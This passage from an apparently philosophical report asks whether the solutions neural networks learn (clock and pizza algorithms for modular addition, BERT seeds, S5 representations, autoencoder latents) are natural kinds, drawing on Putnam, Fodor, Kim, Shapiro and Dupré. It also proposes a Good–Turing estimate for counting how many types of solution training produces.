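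The analogy fails in one respect, because predators keep removing conspicuous animals for as long as the species exists, but nothing corrects an altered weight once training stops. Matthew Slater's version of the account avoids this difficulty because it only requires the properties to stay together reliably enough to support inferences, whatever keeps them together.

Carl Craver's objection to Boyd is harder to avoid. He argues that convention plays a part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. The same problem arises in neural networks when researchers choose a level of description.

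The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi gives causes a more direct role by treating natural kinds as nodes in the network of causes and effects. A property belongs to a kind because of its regular causes and effects. This account allows for several solutions, since different causes can have the same effect, as many diseases cause fever. The account does exclude some candidates. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found affect GPT-2's predictions less than the stable ones do, so they are weaker candidates for causal kinds, even when they have a plausible interpretation.

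Some accounts of natural kinds would rule out universality. Biologists who classify animals by ancestry would not count a creature from a distant planet as a cat, however much it resembled one. If features were kinds of this sort, two separately trained networks could never share one, even if their circuits were identical. The 100 BERT models could share features, because they all descend from the same pretrained weights. The universality hypothesis is about features that arise independently, so it requires kinds defined by their intrinsic properties, as gold is, rather than by ancestry.

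### One kind at a more abstract level

McCracken and colleagues come closest to the view that there is a single, more abstract kind, since they treat clock and pizza as two ways of carrying out one algorithm. Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar idea called multiple realisability, that one kind of thing can exist in many physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam. Humans, birds and octopuses, for example, all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain is the same kind of state in all of them, it cannot be identical to any one type of brain state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as another probable example, and water as something that is not multiply realisable.

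Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from pain to whole sciences. For Fodor, the natural kinds of a science are roughly the ones that appear in its laws. Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchange. People have paid one another with shell beads, banknotes and signed cheques, and a physical description of all these payments would be a long list of unrelated cases. Monetary exchange is therefore a kind in economics, but almost certainly not in physics. By the same reasoning, an algorithm could be a natural kind even if the weights of the networks that run it have nothing interesting in common.

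Temperature is a scientifically respectable example of such a kind. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid it takes a somewhat different form, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still use a single concept for all three.

Some broad groupings do less well, as Kim argues in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are called jade. Suppose people examined millions of pieces of jade, found that all were green, and then discovered that every piece was jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the colour of nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws joined by a shared name, and evidence for one doesn't support the other. In Kim's terms, the generalisation is not projectible, because observing some instances gives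 no reason to expect the same of the rest.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the point with a medical example. If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it has also helped 50,000 people who have "arthritis or lupus", but this is no evidence about whether it helps people with lupus. Kim asks why pain should be any different from jade, if its physical forms vary as much as Putnam and Fodor believe. A discovery about pain in humans might not hold for a creature with a very different nervous system. Kim proposes looking for narrower kinds, such as human pain, which brings his position close to the comparison with diamond and graphite.

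Whether clock and pizza networks together form a kind like jade depends on which generalisation we consider. Someone who had studied only clock networks would wrongly expect each circle of a pizza network to favour the correct answer by the same margin for every pair of inputs. But McCracken and colleagues confirmed in three designs that most first-layer neurons respond to one wave in each input, which makes this generalisation more like a law about temperature. The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies may be another such law, but the theorem behind it assumes the clock formula and would need adjusting for the weaker logits of a pizza network.

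Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that many supposed cases of multiple realisation are not real ones. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium corkscrew are not two realisations of the same kind in any interesting sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. To count as different realisations, two mechanisms must differ in ways that matter to the job. But Shapiro says that mechanisms that differ in this way will share only a few "numbingly dull" laws, such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

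Both sides of this dilemma apply to the networks. The neurons in the two models that Zhong and colleagues published average points in much the same way. In that respect, the models are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, and they don't need a more abstract kind to unite them. By contrast, the description "solve parts of the problem and add up the results" covers many networks that differ in important ways, but it predicts little more than that they solve the problem.

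The abstract-kind answer is most convincing between these extremes, where a description covers real differences and still supports a risky prediction. The number of frequencies is a reasonable example. A follower of Shapiro could reply that the prediction holds only because all the networks add up scores from several circles, and so do not differ in the way that matters. This is probably right, but it hardly weakens the case for universality, because the universality hypothesis predicts that the networks will share a causal property.

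Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro's argument assumes the abstract property and the properties that realise it belong to the same object, although the abstract property may belong to a whole and the others to its parts. This objection fits neural networks, where a pattern of logits belongs to the whole network and phases belong to single neurons. Rosenberg (2001) also criticises Shapiro's argument, on the grounds that whatever produces multiple realisation in nature also produces differences that matter causally.

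Mark Couch's example of octopus and primate eyes shows how such differences can be found. The eyes contain different pigments and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Their functions are therefore similar but not the same. Couch points out that anyone claiming multiple realisation has to show both that the mechanisms differ and that the function is identical. Anyone arguing from divergence has to show the same two things. The clock and pizza example falls short mainly in showing that the mechanisms differ, and the BERT example mainly in showing that the function is identical.

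William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that philosophers find multiple realisation everywhere because they describe mental states coarsely and brain states in fine detail. Researchers can make the same mistake with networks. If they judge performance by a single accuracy figure but compare mechanisms neuron by neuron, they will almost certainly find equal performance and different mechanisms.

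Even sceptics about multiple realisation allow that computation may be a special case. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* accepts that mental processes might be abstract computations that almost any material could carry out. It denies that this would explain why sciences such as geology exist, since geological processes are not computations. The algorithms of neural networks are computations, so this concession makes the abstract answer more plausible for them than for pain.

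### Descriptions that suit a researcher's aims

Block describes a view on which nature has real divisions at many levels. When a computer makes an error because of a fault in its program, we can explain the error in terms of the program, and the explanation applies to every machine that runs it. But only the hardware can explain an error caused by vibration, so neither level is correct for every purpose.

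Williams and colleagues apply a similar view to neural networks. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without assuming that only one level is real. Likewise, one division of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. If Williams and colleagues are right, it may be better to ask what someone can do with a description of a network as a clock than whether the clock is a natural kind. Paulo and Belrose come close to this position on autoencoders. They regard the latents as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a universal list of the features the model really uses.

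Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept only part of this view. They believe there is a fact about how a network computes its answers, and they call an explanation faithful if its steps match the network's own. But they hold that the best explanation depends on who needs it and why. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. The researcher's theories matter too. Using a sparse autoencoder, for example, means assuming that features are directions in activation space and that few of them are active at once.

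Some philosophers would give up the concept of natural kinds. Ian Hacking proposed to "delete every mention of natural kinds", partly because people apply the term to many different ways of classifying things. Conventionalists go further and deny that any classification is closer to nature than another, so they consider a botanist's categories no more natural than a cook's.

But classifications can serve different aims and still be natural. John Dupré defends promiscuous realism, the view that the world has many real divisions that cut across one another. Florists count calla lilies as lilies, while botanists place them in a different genus, but both groupings may reflect real similarities. People choose the grouping that suits their interests, but the similarities exist whatever those interests are.

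The S5 networks that Stander and colleagues trained contain such cross-cutting groups. Neurons for the same subgroup could use different representations, and neurons for different subgroups could share one. Grouping the neurons by subgroup therefore cuts across grouping them by representation. This is a problem for accounts such as Ellis's, on which overlapping natural kinds must fit inside one another, as species fit inside genera, but it is what one would expect if Dupré is right.

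Anjan Chakravartty argues that realism of this liberal sort ends up as conventionalism, because it accepts so many groupings. For neural networks, the best defence is that a grouping can turn out to be wrong. Hacking makes a similar point about social categories. People invented the categories "child abuse" and "satanic ritual abuse", but investigators who examined reported cases of satanic ritual abuse in Britain in the 1990s found no evidence for them. Wu and colleagues had their own reasons for describing S5 networks in terms of ρ-sets, but 45 of their 100 networks visibly departed from that description, and changing the researchers' aims would not have made it fit.

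### Whether new types of solution keep appearing

The comparison with diamond and graphite would fail if every seed produced its own type of solution. To test this, researchers could keep the design and the data fixed, train networks from more and more seeds, sort them into types, and see whether the number of types levels off. If it does, training probably has a limited number of attractors. If new types keep appearing at the same rate, the networks have no stable kinds at that level of description.

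The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use related methods to judge how many species they have yet to discover. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as

(number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations).

Suppose 50 runs include three types that each appear only once. The chance that the next run shows a new type is then about 3/50, or 6 per cent, because if each of the 50 runs in turn had come last, exactly three would have shown a new type. Using this estimate to count the solutions that training finds is this report's suggestion, not an established method.

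The answer depends heavily on what counts as a type. Suppose networks trained on addition modulo 59 always use three frequencies, and every set of three is equally likely. The table gives the average Good–Turing estimate researchers would get from such networks.

| Basis for sorting | Possible types | Chance of a new type after 50 runs | Chance of a new type after 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact frequencies | 3,654 | 99% | 87% |
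| Frequencies, ignoring renumbering | 126 | 68% | 2% |
| Number of frequencies | 1 | 0% | 0% |

After 500 runs, a researcher who recorded the exact frequencies would still find something new in nearly every run, while one who treated renumbered networks as the same would have found almost every type. The second count is more informative about attractors because it ignores differences due only to how the inputs are numbered.

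The number of types can level off without the types being natural kinds. If someone sorted networks by whether their first weight is positive or negative, the count would stop at two, but knowing a network's type would reveal nothing else about it. Kim's requirement still applies, so a network's type has to predict something the researcher did not use for sorting, such as how the network responds to new inputs or to the removal of a circle.

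Some cases look favourable by this test. Five of the six useful representations of S5 appeared in the 50 extra networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained, and the mathematics of the group rules out a seventh. In the grammar experiments with mixed data, every run that settled ended with one of two rules, and each rule predicts how a model will answer unfamiliar questions.

Other cases are unresolved. Nobody seems to have sorted Wu and colleagues' 45 exceptional networks into a complete list of types. If a few defects recur, they may be further attractors, but if nearly every network has its own defect, training may have stopped before reaching a stable solution. The BERT models are harder to count because they differ by degrees, so the number of types depends on where the researcher draws the lines. If the count changed whenever the lines moved slightly, that would suggest the types are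 artificial.

Autoencoders allow a similar calculation for individual features. About 35 per cent of the latents in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine autoencoders appeared in none of the other eight. Whichever autoencoder came last would therefore have added about that share of new latents, and a tenth would probably add nearly the same share. The list of distinct latents was clearly still growing, even though all nine autoencoders were trained on the same model.

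For language models trained from scratch, there are too few seeds to tell much about which types of solution exist. PolyPythias has ten seeds for each model size. If a fifth of all possible runs produced undiscovered types of solution, a sample of ten runs would include none of them about 11 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent did, a sample of 50 would include none about 8 per cent of the time.
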